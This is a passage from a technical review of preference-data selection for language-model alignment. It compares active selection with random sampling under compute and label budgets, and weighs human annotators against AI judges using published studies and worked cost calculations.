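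(The tables also contradict a remark in the paper's text, that stabilisation never led to meaningful gains in win rate. For Gemma-2B with Beaver the gain was 21 points. With three runs and a spread of 20 points, though, it is hard to know what to make of it.)

### Two explanations for the losses

Oh and colleagues attribute the result to the quality of the candidates. Modern models learn so much in pretraining that DPO mostly adjusts their style. In online training, the candidates are the current model's own responses, so almost any pair is relevant to what the model does next. A random sample of these pairs is varied and takes no extra computing to choose, which Oh and colleagues call "cheap diversity".

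This would explain a tie, because it matters little which pairs the annotators see if nearly all of them are informative. But it does not explain why the selection rule lost by 19 points for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, when neither method's result varied by more than about a point between runs. A loss that large means the rule was picking worse-than-average pairs.

The rule's formula suggests some reasons why selection might not repay its computing. The rule prefers pairs that the model already separates widely, and a label that confirms a confident prediction hardly changes the model. Its entropy estimate grows with the length of the responses, so it may be choosing prompts that call for long answers instead of ones that the model is unsure about. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implied reward is zero and the margin contains no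 information. The paper does not directly test any of these explanations, which would require a run that selects the smallest margins instead of the largest.

The researchers acknowledge several limits to their results. They tested one selection rule and name others that might behave differently, including methods that choose varied examples for each batch. All the models have seven billion parameters or fewer. The researchers suspect that stronger pretraining makes selection even less useful at 70 billion parameters and above, but they call the question open. The prompts come from two collections and do not cover programming or long reasoning. Since a model produced every label, the experiments cannot show how well the rule would work with human annotators, who disagree with one another.

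### Comparison with the ActiveDPO experiments

Lin and colleagues had tested the same family of rule as a baseline for ActiveDPO, and it did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. The two studies agree on that point but disagree about whether active selection in general is worthwhile. The obvious difference between them is the rule each proposes. ActiveDPO's rule keeps each batch varied, while the entropy-and-margin rule could fill a batch with near-copies.

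A direct comparison supports this explanation. Lin and colleagues ran both rules on the same models with the same reward models, and only their own did well throughout. The model's prior knowledge is a less convincing explanation, because Gemma-2B appears in both studies. The margin rule did well on it in Lin and colleagues' experiments, but in those of Oh and colleagues it was ahead only in settings where at least one run of random selection seems to have collapsed.

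The number of labels may also matter. ActiveDPO collected 50 labels a round, so it would need 200 rounds to reach the 10,000 used in a single run here. A method's lead shrinks as the learning curves flatten, even if g stays the same. A comparison made only at the end of a long run can therefore miss a real saving, but it cannot turn a saving into a loss of 19 points.

The tasks and measures differ too. Lin and colleagues used Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, and compared average rewards. A few very high scores can raise an average, while a win rate counts only how often the new answer is better. With DeBERTa as judge, several win rates in the harmlessness experiments were above 96%, which leaves little room for any method to outperform the others.

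### When the labels already exist

A developer who already owns a labelled dataset may still want to train on less of it. The break-even condition then needs a different price. Suppose that the dataset has N examples, scoring one costs s, and training on one costs t. A developer who selects K of them pays N·s for scoring and K·t for training. If random selection needs g times as many examples for the same quality, selection pays when

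g > 1 + (N/K) · (s/t).

This is the earlier condition with the training cost t in place of the label price c and without the set-up cost. The change matters because s and t are close. Training on an example and computing its gradient for a score both take a forward and a backward pass, so s equals t if the same model does both, and the threshold is then 1 + N/K. But random selection needs at most the whole dataset, so g cannot exceed N/K. A gradient method therefore cannot save computing in a single epoch if the scoring model is as large as the model in training. A method that needs only a forward pass has s equal to a third of t and can save computing, but if it keeps a tenth of the data, g must be above 4.3.

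ActiveDPO shows how a method can easily fail to save computing but still save money when labels come from humans. In each of its rounds, scoring takes 7.5 times as many gradients as training. If labels were free, g would have to exceed 8.5 for selection to save computing, even without counting the computing needed to generate responses. At the middle price for human labels, each label costs as much as 35 minutes of GPU time, while the computing takes 6.5 GPU-seconds per label, so a g of 1.003 is enough to cover it.

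A method with a g of 1 or less cannot save money at any label price, because the threshold never falls below 1. If g is below 1, more expensive labels increase the loss. At a g of 0.8, the developer buys 25% more labels than random selection would need, and also pays for the scoring.

### Computing budgets in instruction tuning

The most thorough test of selection under a computing budget is in instruction tuning. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fine-tuned more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama 2 family. The pool held about 270,000 examples, or 96 million tokens. They selected data to improve performance on one of three benchmarks, guided by a few dozen to a few hundred examples from that benchmark. Each run's budget had to cover both scoring the whole pool and training on the chosen examples.

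They sorted selection methods into four classes by the computing that a score requires.

| Class | Basis of the score | Forward passes per example | Operations for the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | Words shared with the benchmark examples | About 0 | 10⁸ |
| Embedding | Similarity to those examples, according to a small model | Well under 1 | 4.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Perplexity | How improbable the text is under a language model | 1 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
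| Gradient | How far training on the example would improve results on the benchmark examples | 3 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ |

The gradient class also needs the gradient of the benchmark examples, but only once for the whole pool. LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, represents this class. Its total compute includes the short training run it needs before it can compute useful gradients.

The perplexity and gradient methods used a seven-billion-parameter model for scoring, regardless of the size of the model being trained. The next table shows the ratio of scoring operations to the operations needed to train for one epoch on the entire pool, using the paper's per-token operation counts for each model.

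| Model in training | Perplexity scoring | Gradient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 34% | 184% |
| 13 billion | 18% | 98% |
| 70 billion | 3% | 17% |

For the smallest model, gradient selection takes nearly twice as much computing as training on all the data. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, selecting data by word overlap or embeddings gave the best models for a given amount of computing, although perplexity became competitive at 13 billion when larger shares of the data were used. At 70 billion, perplexity and gradients did better than word overlap and embeddings.

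To find the point where the order changes, Yin and Rush fitted a curve to each method's results,

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) · (1 − e^(−λC/C_full)),

where P₀ is performance before fine-tuning, P_max is the most that fine-tuning can achieve, C is all the computing spent on scoring and training, C_full is the amount for the whole dataset, and λ measures how much a method gets out of each unit of computing. Extrapolating from the smaller models, they estimated that perplexity selection becomes worthwhile when the model in training is about five times as large as the scoring model, and gradient selection when it is about ten times as large.

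Because C includes scoring, the curve predicts that a model improves even when the developer scores the pool and then trains on nothing. The exact ratios of five and ten are therefore doubtful. The runs at 70 billion parameters, where the ratio was ten, are better evidence, since the methods that use more computing did perform better there.

A developer who trains several specialised models can also save computing by calculating the pool's gradients only once, because they do not depend on the target benchmark. With a seven-billion-parameter model and the knowledge test MMLU, LESS matched the options that use the least computing after 10 tasks and outperformed them at 20. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it matched them after 5 tasks and outperformed them at 10.

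When only the computing for training counted, LESS was consistently the best method. Its scores were good but took too much computing to produce. The study is therefore good evidence that saving computing is different from saving labels. It also remains more current than most work from 2024, because it measures the computing for both selection and training in operations, so a change in the price of a GPU-hour affects them equally. However, it used finished answers rather than preference pairs, and its methods that need little computing depend on having examples of the target task.

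### Filtering labelled preference data

Studies of preference data have mostly compared a filtered subset with the full dataset. This comparison overstates the benefit of filtering, because training on a random subset is also faster than training on the full dataset.

The clearest example is *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). Its method uses a DPO-trained model and its reference model to compute the implicit reward of both responses in each pair. It subtracts the rejected response's reward from the preferred response's and keeps the tenth of the pairs with the smallest result. The subtraction depends on which response was preferred, so a developer cannot use the method to decide which labels to buy.

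On the Skywork dataset, Qi and colleagues report that scoring, selection and DPO training on the chosen tenth took 83 minutes, 34% less than the 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. They did not time training on a random tenth, but it would take about 13 minutes if training time is proportional to the amount of data. Scoring and selection would then account for the other 70 minutes.

The operation counts are consistent with this. Scoring a pair takes four forward passes, because each of the two responses goes through two models. Training on a pair takes the equivalent of eight, because each response needs a forward and a backward pass through the model being trained and a forward pass through the reference model. Scoring the whole dataset should therefore take about 63 minutes, half as long as training on it.

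A filtered tenth takes more than six times as long as a random one, so g has to be above 6 to make up for the extra time. The next table shows each trained model's length-corrected win rate, in per cent, against a fixed reference on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Dataset | Random tenth | Filtered tenth | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 16.6 | 17.9 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 19.6 | 20.6 | 18.1 |
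| UltraFeedback | 17.5 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 18.6 | 19.9 | 18.7 |

On SHP and UltraFeedback, the filtered tenth matches the full dataset and scores only about a point above the random tenth. The match suggests a g of about 10, but on a flat curve a one-point difference in score corresponds to an enormous difference in data. Without the correction for length, the random tenth of UltraFeedback does better than the full dataset, and g has no sensible value. On Skywork, training on a random tenth gives a better model than training on the full dataset, with or without the correction, and takes about 13 minutes. Filtering takes another 70 minutes and adds one more point.

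The filter from Qi and colleagues selects pairs with small reward gaps, whereas the online DPO rule that lost to random selection favours large ones. SDPO, a competing filter that favours large margins, did no better than a random tenth of the data on any of the four datasets by the table's measure. The two kinds of gap are not quite the same, since Qi and colleagues use the label to give theirs a sign. Their smallest values are therefore large negative ones, where the model confidently prefers the losing response. Such a pair may be a valuable correction or a labelling error. Qi and colleagues call negative gaps undesirable, yet their filter ranks them first. This may be why reward models trained on the top 5% of SHP reached only 63% accuracy, compared with 71% for the top 10%, although halving the data could also have caused the drop.

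*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) filters pairs with richer labels, each of which concerns one aspect of an answer, such as its honesty. A small reward model for each aspect predicts how strongly that aspect favours the labelled winner, from −1 to 1. The method adds up the predictions for the aspects other than the labelled one, reverses the sign, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. For example, if a pair is labelled for honesty and the other aspects favour the winner by 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2, its total is −1.1 and the method will probably keep it. If the predictions are −0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.8 and the method will probably discard the pair.

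Nearly 30% of the examples in UltraFeedback contain an open conflict between aspects. The paper reports that DPO on 30% of the data gave better results than DPO on all of it. Selecting this subset requires training and running extra reward models, a cost that choosing 30% at random would avoid. The selection rule also needs pairs that already have a labelled winner, so it can reduce only the cost of training.

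Other methods can select pairs before anyone has labelled them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, score every response to a prompt, for example by its similarity to an answer from GPT-4o. They keep prompts whose responses have a high average score and a low variance, on the theory that a choice between two good answers teaches more than a choice between two bad ones. They put the cost of scoring at about half a cent per prompt. A developer who labels a third of the prompts scores three for each label, which adds 1.5 cents to the cost of the label. At the $0.67 per label that the paper takes from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, g has to exceed only about 1.02 for selection to repay its computing, not counting the cost of generating the responses.

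It is hard to tell whether g exceeds 1.02. Training with DPO on a selected third of UltraFeedback raised Llama-3-8B's AlpacaEval win rate to 17.7%, compared with 13.5% for a random third and 18.2% for the full dataset. Mistral-7B reached 6.7% with the selected third and 6.8% with the random third. With SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, the gain from selection on Llama-3-8B was far larger, with 25.2% for the selected third and 4.9% for the random third. But the model scored 4.0% before this training, so the random third barely improved its score, and the training setting may have suited only the selected third.

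The paper's other dataset, Preference-Dissection, has human labels. The selected third and the random third differed by at most about three points on any win rate, neither was consistently better, and the full dataset did no better than either. An experiment cannot measure how much data a method saves when using three or ten times as much data makes no difference.

### GradAlign and unreliable rewards

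Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers needs no preference labels, and any computing spent on selection is unavailable for training. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient of each candidate problem with the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems. Each round, it trains on the 1,280 of 5,120 candidates whose gradients are closest in direction to that average.

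The paper gives a formula for the extra computing, relative to training:

overhead = (candidates × attempts per candidate + trusted problems × attempts per trusted problem) / (selected problems × attempts per selected problem).

With 16 attempts at each candidate and at each of 200 trusted problems, and 128 attempts at each selected problem, the overhead is (81,920 + 3,200)/163,840, or 52%. The paper states about 65%. Its appendix gets closer to that figure by adding the computing used to generate the candidates' attempts, but it leaves out the computing used to generate the training attempts. Including both gives 52% again.

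An overhead of half is much lower than expected from the earlier condition for a gradient method whose scoring model is as large as the one in training. The saving comes from computing the scores less precisely. Scoring uses 16 attempts per problem and training uses 128, so scoring a problem takes an eighth as much computing as training on it. The resulting scores are noisy. Two sets of similarity scores, computed with 32 attempts each, had a correlation of only 0.30, though this was still enough to rank problems usefully.

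GradAlign's lead over random selection was largest when the candidate problems were poorest. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the rewards for half of the training problems with coin tosses. GradAlign's first selection contained 18% of these corrupted problems, and it reached 44.4% accuracy on held-out competition mathematics, compared with 37.2% for random selection. In another, only about 12% of the problems belonged to the target task, a number puzzle, and GradAlign reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 10.4% for random selection. On a large collection of ordinary web problems, the lead was much smaller, at 47.1% to 45.0%. Both methods trained for the same number of steps in each comparison, so random selection used about a third less computing. More steps would not necessarily have helped random selection, because its accuracy on the web problems fell after step 120.

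This is broadly consistent with the result for online DPO. In those experiments the current model wrote every candidate in response to a prompt from the target task, so there was little bad data for a selection rule to avoid.

The experiment with coin tosses also tested a rule that selects problems the model solves about half the time. In theory these are the most informative, for the same reason as comparisons between equally rated answers. But problems with random rewards also appear to have a 50% success rate, and 82% of the problems the rule first selected were corrupted. The model ended at 15.2%, less than half of what random selection achieved. A rule of this kind would likewise select pairs of answers on which people are evenly divided.

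## Human disagreement and the use of AI judges

Annotators disagree about a large share of real preference pairs, and a developer pays full price for a label even when the verdict is nearly random. Experiments that use reward models as annotators cannot measure this cost, but studies of human annotators give a rough idea. A developer can avoid most human labels by using a language model as the judge, which costs far less but introduces its own errors.

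### How often people disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined human disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair, and they took opposite sides on 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair, and they took opposite sides on 24%. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

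The 39% is less serious than it sounds, because a single dissenter among four counts as disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 pairs. If each annotator departs from the usual verdict 11% of the time, any two agree on 80% of pairs and a group of four splits on 38%, so the two findings are compatible.

Annotators disagree more about some topics than others. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, a study of hate speech on TikTok, two annotators agreed on 56% to 69% of the comments about contested topics and on over 90% of those about clear-cut ones.

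Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed preference pairs to find out why annotators had disagreed. The most common cause was length, which contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and annotators disagreed about which length they preferred. Formatting and unclear requests each contributed to between a fifth and a third of the disputes. Factual errors and similar faults contributed to only 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most disputes therefore come from differences in taste, which more careful annotators would not resolve.

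Whether a selection method favours disputed pairs depends on the score it uses. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority verdicts from MultiPref. On average, it gave the preferred response a probability of 0.79 when annotators agreed and 0.66 when most called the pair a tie. Its preferences were about as strong on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. A rule that selects pairs with close scores would therefore pick up extra ties, but it would not especially favour pairs on which people take opposite sides.

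### Time spent on hard examples

MITRE, an American research organisation, warns that active learning can choose complex examples that take annotators much longer to label than random ones, so labelling fewer examples does not necessarily cost less. Timings from older language tasks support this warning. When researchers recorded how long people took to mark the names of people, organisations and places in text, the time seemed to depend on how hard each decision was, and differed little between annotators.

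Selection still saved time in some of these older tasks. In one experiment on grammatical tagging, a selection method reached the target accuracy in 77% fewer hours than random selection, which is a g of 4.3 if g is defined by hours instead of labels. In another experiment, a method that took annotation time into account saved up to 54% of the hours, a g of up to 2.2.

However, tagging a sentence is very different from comparing two long answers. The time *Skywork-Reward-V2* annotators spent on a preference pair varied by a factor of thirty. Selection could therefore raise the price considerably, but this variation does not show whether the slow pairs were the closely matched ones, so the 20% surcharge used earlier for hard pairs is still a guess.

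### How disagreement lowers g

A simple model shows how much disagreement matters. Suppose that each annotator independently gives the opposite of the usual verdict with probability e. Two annotators then agree with probability

A = (1 − e)² + e².

When the current scores give each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, this noise multiplies the Fisher information in a label by (1 − 2e)². This factor equals 2A − 1, so a developer can calculate it from the agreement rate A. It is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only half the time.

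The next table applies the factor to a hypothetical selection method that has a g of 2 when selected and random pairs are equally noisy. People agree on 80% of the random pairs, which gives those labels a factor of 0.6.

| Agreement on selected pairs | Factor, 2A − 1 | Compared with random pairs | Effective g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 65% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
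| 60% | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.7 |

A fifteen-point drop in agreement cancels a twofold saving. The model is crude because it treats every disagreement as noise and applies the same factor to random pairs, many of which are not close. But the agreement rates in the table are well within the range seen across topics among the TikTok annotators.

Paying several people to judge each selected pair is a poor remedy. At 65% agreement, a single annotator's error rate e is about 23%, and the majority of three annotators is wrong 13% of the time. The factor is 0.3 for a single verdict and 0.55 for the majority verdict, but three single verdicts on different pairs would add up to 0.9 for the same money. Repeat labels are more useful in test data, or for finding out which pairs people dispute.

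### Pairs that are too hard for the model

Hard pairs may also be harmful when their labels are correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that models learn preference pairs in a consistent order. They tracked 300 test pairs across 40 DPO runs (four models, each trained on ten samples of data), and the models learned largely the same pairs last every time.

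To rank a whole dataset by difficulty, the researchers split it in half, trained a model on one half with DPO, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeated this with other splits and averaged the results. They then trained four models of seven to nine billion parameters on only the easiest 50% or 60% of the pairs. These models consistently outperformed models trained on all the pairs. On UltraFeedback, adding the difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

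The harm from keeping hard pairs depends on the size of the model. In a separate experiment with Qwen 2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with three billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. A developer with a much larger model might therefore lose nothing by keeping the hard pairs, but the experiment covered only three sizes, which is too few to extrapolate from safely.

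Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are not mainly labelling errors, because reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not help. This result rules out labels that are mostly backwards, but the labels could still be random, since reversing random labels leaves them random.

Their measure of difficulty also requires the label. Loss is highest on pairs where a trained model favours the response that people rejected, and only moderate where the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A method that selects pairs with close scores before labelling may therefore choose different pairs. The filter saves no labels, and training its six scoring models, each on half of the data, takes as much compute as three runs on the full dataset.

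### The price of an AI label

An AI judge is a language model or reward model that supplies preference labels in place of people. Lee and colleagues, who put the human price at $0.67 in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06 in 2023. The judge read 830 tokens and wrote a 61-token explanation. It did this twice, with the two summaries in opposite order, because language models tend to favour a response for its position. At $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written,

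2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057.

Token prices change quickly, so the token counts will stay useful longer than the total cost. One label takes 1,660 input tokens and 122 output tokens. The table gives its cost at GPT-4's 2023 price and at three lower prices, round numbers chosen for illustration. The last column assumes the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time instead of 61.

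| Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per label | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 (GPT-4, 2023) | $60 | 5.7 cents | 17 cents |
| $3 | $15 | 0.7 cents | 3.5 cents |
| $1 | $5 | 0.2 cents | 1.2 cents |
| $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.02 cents | 0.1 cents |

A judge that reasons at length can cancel out much of the saving from a lower token price. When the judge writes only a short explanation, most of the cost comes from reading, so the cost also rises with the length of the answers.

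Actual costs fall near the bottom of this range. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, GPT-5.2 classified 25,974 comments for $28, or 0.11 cents each, although the comments were short and each was read only once. Li and colleagues paid ¥0.32 to have GPT-3.5 judge nine responses to a prompt. If it compared all 36 pairs, that is about 0.13 cents per pair, 1/700 of the cost they report for three human annotators.

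Replacing human annotators with AI can cut the price of a label by a factor of ten to several hundred, while most estimates of g lie between 1 and 3. If AI labels are good enough, the developer saves far more by switching to them than by choosing better pairs for people to judge.

### Models trained on AI labels

Lee and colleagues trained two sets of models, one on human labels and one on labels from the language model PaLM 2, and asked people to compare their outputs. For summaries, people preferred the AI-labelled model to the starting model 71% of the time and the human-labelled model 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in direct comparisons people liked the two about equally. In a test of harmlessness, raters judged 88% of the AI-labelled model's answers harmless, and 76% of the human-labelled model's.

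These results are good evidence for AI labels because people did the judging. They are also surprising, because the AI labels were noticeably less accurate. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human preferences with 74% accuracy for summaries and 68% for helpful dialogue, compared with 79% and 76% for those trained on human labels. Evidently, a small drop in accuracy does not always produce a worse language model.

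Which errors the judge makes may still matter. With a different prompt, the judge's agreement with people on summaries fell from 78.0% to 76.1%, and human evaluators then preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time. Lee and colleagues measured the 78% only on summaries for which the human annotator had been confident, so agreement on close pairs was presumably lower.

After Li and colleagues trained their model on labels from GPT-3.5, it won more human comparisons than before, but the share of its answers that people found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. The answers were better in style but less correct. The labels were right on 78% of open questions but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing.

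They fixed this by giving the judge the known answers. The judge first checks each response's final answer, and any correct response beats any wrong one. It compares the reasoning only if both are correct, and two wrong responses count as a tie. This raised accuracy to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice, and increased the cost per prompt from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35. Satisfaction rose by 2.08% after training on these labels. The judge was an early and weak model, and current ones make far fewer such mistakes. But the fix works only for questions with known answers, not for tasks where quality is a matter of judgement.

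### Active learning or an AI judge: the TikTok experiment

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* directly compares the two ways of saving money. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments, which is classification rather than a choice between two answers. Crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments. The researchers used 3,800 for training and kept 1,200, each with at least three judgements, for development and testing.

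In the active-learning condition, a small language model started with 30 labelled comments and chose 50 more in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The human labels came from the 3,800 already collected. GPT-5.2 labelled the same comments for comparison, and also labelled the rest of a pool of nearly 26,000.

The table gives four small models' macro-F1, which averages performance on hostile and non-hostile comments. The active-learning row is for entropy sampling, which picks the comments on which the model's predictions are least certain. All figures are means over ten runs.

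| Training labels | Label cost | ModernGBERT | german-bert | gbert-base | xlm-r-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human, random | $44 | 0.677 | 0.695 | 0.690 | 0.702 |
| 530 human, active | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 | 0.706 | 0.704 |
| 3,800 human | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 | 0.735 | 0.725 |
| 3,800 from GPT-5.2 | $4.10 | 0.760 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.724 |
| 24,774 from GPT-5.2 | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.759 | 0.752 |

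With the same 3,800 comments, the AI labels gave results about as good as the human labels at about one-eightieth of the cost. When AI labelled the whole pool, its labels gave better results than the human labels on three of the four models, for less than a tenth of the cost. On german-bert, the human labels still gave better results, and adding more AI labels made the result worse.

The researchers conclude that no active-learning strategy reliably outperformed random selection. Over whole learning curves, entropy sampling beat random selection in 11 of 12 combinations of model and label source, but by small margins. A small margin in score can still mean a real saving in labels, because the curves are flat. Averaged over the four models, entropy sampling with human labels led by 0.016, while increasing the number of randomly selected examples labelled from 530 to 3,800 added 0.041. If the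 score rises evenly with each doubling of the labels, random selection would have needed about 1,140 labels to catch up, or 2.2 times as many (g = 2.2). The same calculation gives a g of only 1.1 with labels from GPT-5.2 and 1.3 with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Entropy sampling was also the best of four strategies, so 2.2 is probably too high.

Even taken at face value, a g of 2.2 is too small to offset the price difference, since GPT-5.2 labels cost about 77 times less than human labels. GPT-5.2 could label the entire pool for less than the price of 530 human labels.

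The result depends on how the researchers asked the question. People and AI judges both answered two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays the group negatively. When GPT-5.2 gave a single overall verdict instead, it tended to flag any negative comment with words related to immigration. With 3,800 labels, the two-question version scored 0.018 to 0.050 higher than the single-verdict version. People also struggled with the single question in a pilot, where they agreed only slightly more than chance.

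These numbers may not apply to preference labels. Hostility has a written definition, but there is often no written standard for choosing between two good answers. A language model had also filtered the comments to those about immigration, which left less to gain from using active learning to choose among them. The researchers acknowledge this second limitation and warn that active learning might help more on unfiltered data.

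### Sending likely AI errors to people

Developers can combine AI and human labels. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) have a language model label everything, then use more computing to find its probable mistakes and pay people to judge only those.

1. GPT-4o labels every pair in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model with eight billion parameters trains on these labels and then scores the same pairs. The pairs are ranked by how strongly it supports GPT-4o's verdict.
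3. At the top of the ranking are pairs whose labels fit a clear pattern, and most of these labels are correct. At the very bottom are pairs whose labels contradict the pattern, which the program simply reverses.
4. People judge pairs just above the very bottom, where the reward model finds no clear pattern or mildly disagrees. Each round covers 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the whole dataset.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the most reliable AI labels. The procedure then returns to step 2.
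6. After six or seven rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

People supplied 6% of the labels (about 9,700) for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and 7% (about 6,500) for Reddit summaries. The share of test pairs labelled correctly rose from 74.7% with GPT-4o to 89.6% on the Anthropic data, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the Reddit summaries.

The next table gives win rates (%) of the model after DPO against the model before DPO, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second row uses as many human labels as RLTHF, but on randomly chosen pairs.

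| Labels used for DPO | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5 | 59.8 |
| RLTHF | 58.1 | 62.3 |
| All human | 55.7 | 60.2 |

The computing is cheap. Training and running the reward models for six rounds on the first dataset would take roughly 17 hours on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed, assuming 500-token responses. At the middle price, this would cost about $60, as much as 30 human labels.

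The evidence for how many human labels RLTHF saves is weaker than it looks from the table, because no person labelled anything during the experiment. Xu and colleagues took existing human labels, trained a reward model on them, and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions. This changed 25% of the labels in the first dataset and 20% in the second. They then used the resulting labels in place of new human judgments, both to supply the labels RLTHF needed and to measure accuracy.

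The labels were reversed because human errors get mixed up with the hard pairs the method seeks out, so a wrong label would spread to later rounds. The reversed labels also produced better models than the originals, with a win rate of 55.7% instead of 51.0% on the first dataset. But a developer who sends hard pairs to real annotators will reintroduce those errors.

The correction probably also makes the method look more efficient. Human labels on 6% of the pairs can directly fix at most six percentage points of error, but accuracy rose by 15 points. The rest came from reversing labels automatically and from the reward model generalizing to similar pairs. Generalizing is easier when a reward model has already removed the verdicts that do not fit a pattern.

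### Predicting which pairs need a person

*Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes a different approach that predicts the quality of a whole mixture of labels instead of looking for individual mistakes. The team at Ai2, an American research institute, built MultiPref for this purpose, with labels from both people and GPT-4.

Researchers trained reward models on different mixtures of human and AI labels and tested each model on the RewardBench benchmark. They then fitted a regression to predict the test score from the kinds of pairs that people had labelled, for example how many had long prompts or similar responses. The regression includes squared terms, so it can represent a benefit that shrinks as people label more pairs of the same kind. A program can use the regression to compare many mixtures without training a reward model on each, and choose the one with the highest predicted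 score.

On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels outperformed human labels alone. The team found similar patterns on other datasets, including HelpSteer2. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. Miranda suggests that simple pairs may not need a human label, and that the most complex ones may be as hard for people as for a language model. If so, a method that always sends the hardest pairs to annotators would use human labels where they may add little.

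Reducing the share of human labels from 100% to 37% cuts the human labelling cost by a factor of 2.7. This factor is not g, because the baseline is human labels alone rather than a random mixture of the same size. The team also needed both human and AI labels for every pair, and many trained reward models, before the predictor could work, so a developer saves money only if the predictor also works on new data.

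### Combining AI and human verdicts in evaluation

The division of labour is easier to analyse for evaluation, in which a developer only wants to know an average, such as how often people prefer one model to another. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the cheapest way to estimate it with a given precision. An AI judge rates every item, and a person also rates some of them, chosen at random with probability π. Each item contributes

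G + (H − G) · ξ/π,

where G is the AI rating, H is the human one, and ξ is 1 if a person rated the item and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π makes the human corrections stand in for the items that no person saw, so the average is unbiased even if the AI judge is not.

If π is the same for all items, its best value is

π = √[(c_g/c_h) · M / (V − M)],

where c_g and c_h are the prices of an AI and a human rating, M is the mean squared error of the AI ratings, and V is the variance of the human ones. If M is nearly as large as V, the AI judge is of no use, and people should rate everything.

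Suppose people prefer each of two models half the time, which makes V 0.25, and a human verdict costs $2.05. If the AI judge gives plain verdicts, M is its error rate. The last column compares the cost with that of reaching the same precision using only human verdicts.

| AI error rate | AI price | Items sent to people | Cost compared with people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.01 | 3.5% | 26% |
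| 10% | $0.01 | 6% | 47% |
| 20% | $0.01 | 14% | 86% |
| 25% | $0.01 | All | 100% |
| 10% | $0.20 | 26% | 76% |

The saving shrinks as the AI judge's error rate or relative price rises. A judge with an error rate of about 25%, like GPT-4o in the first RLTHF experiment, would save nothing. It would do better if it gave well-calibrated probabilities instead of verdicts, because a probability of 55% has a smaller squared error than a wrong verdict.

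The developer can save more by choosing which items people rate. The best probability of having people rate an item is proportional to the square root of the AI judge's expected squared error on it, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the judge is wrong on 2% of easy items and 18% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. People should then rate about 2.5% of the easy items and 7.6% of the hard ones. The cost falls from 47% to 38% of the human-only cost, although the judge's average error rate is still 10%. If the judge were equally unreliable on every item, choosing items would save nothing more.

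Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on Chatbot Arena, a collection of comparisons between models, by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of five percentage points. But both raters were models, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as the expensive one and a smaller model trained to imitate it as the cheap one. In a test with real human labels, on whether answers to questions were correct and supported by a source, combining the two raters still helped, but actively choosing which items humans labelled was little better than sampling at a fixed rate. The AI judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor to show where it was wrong.

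The method does not transfer directly to training. A few weighted human ratings can correct the error in an average, but they do not correct the individual AI labels, so a model trained on the data will still learn from the wrong ones.

### What AI judges may miss

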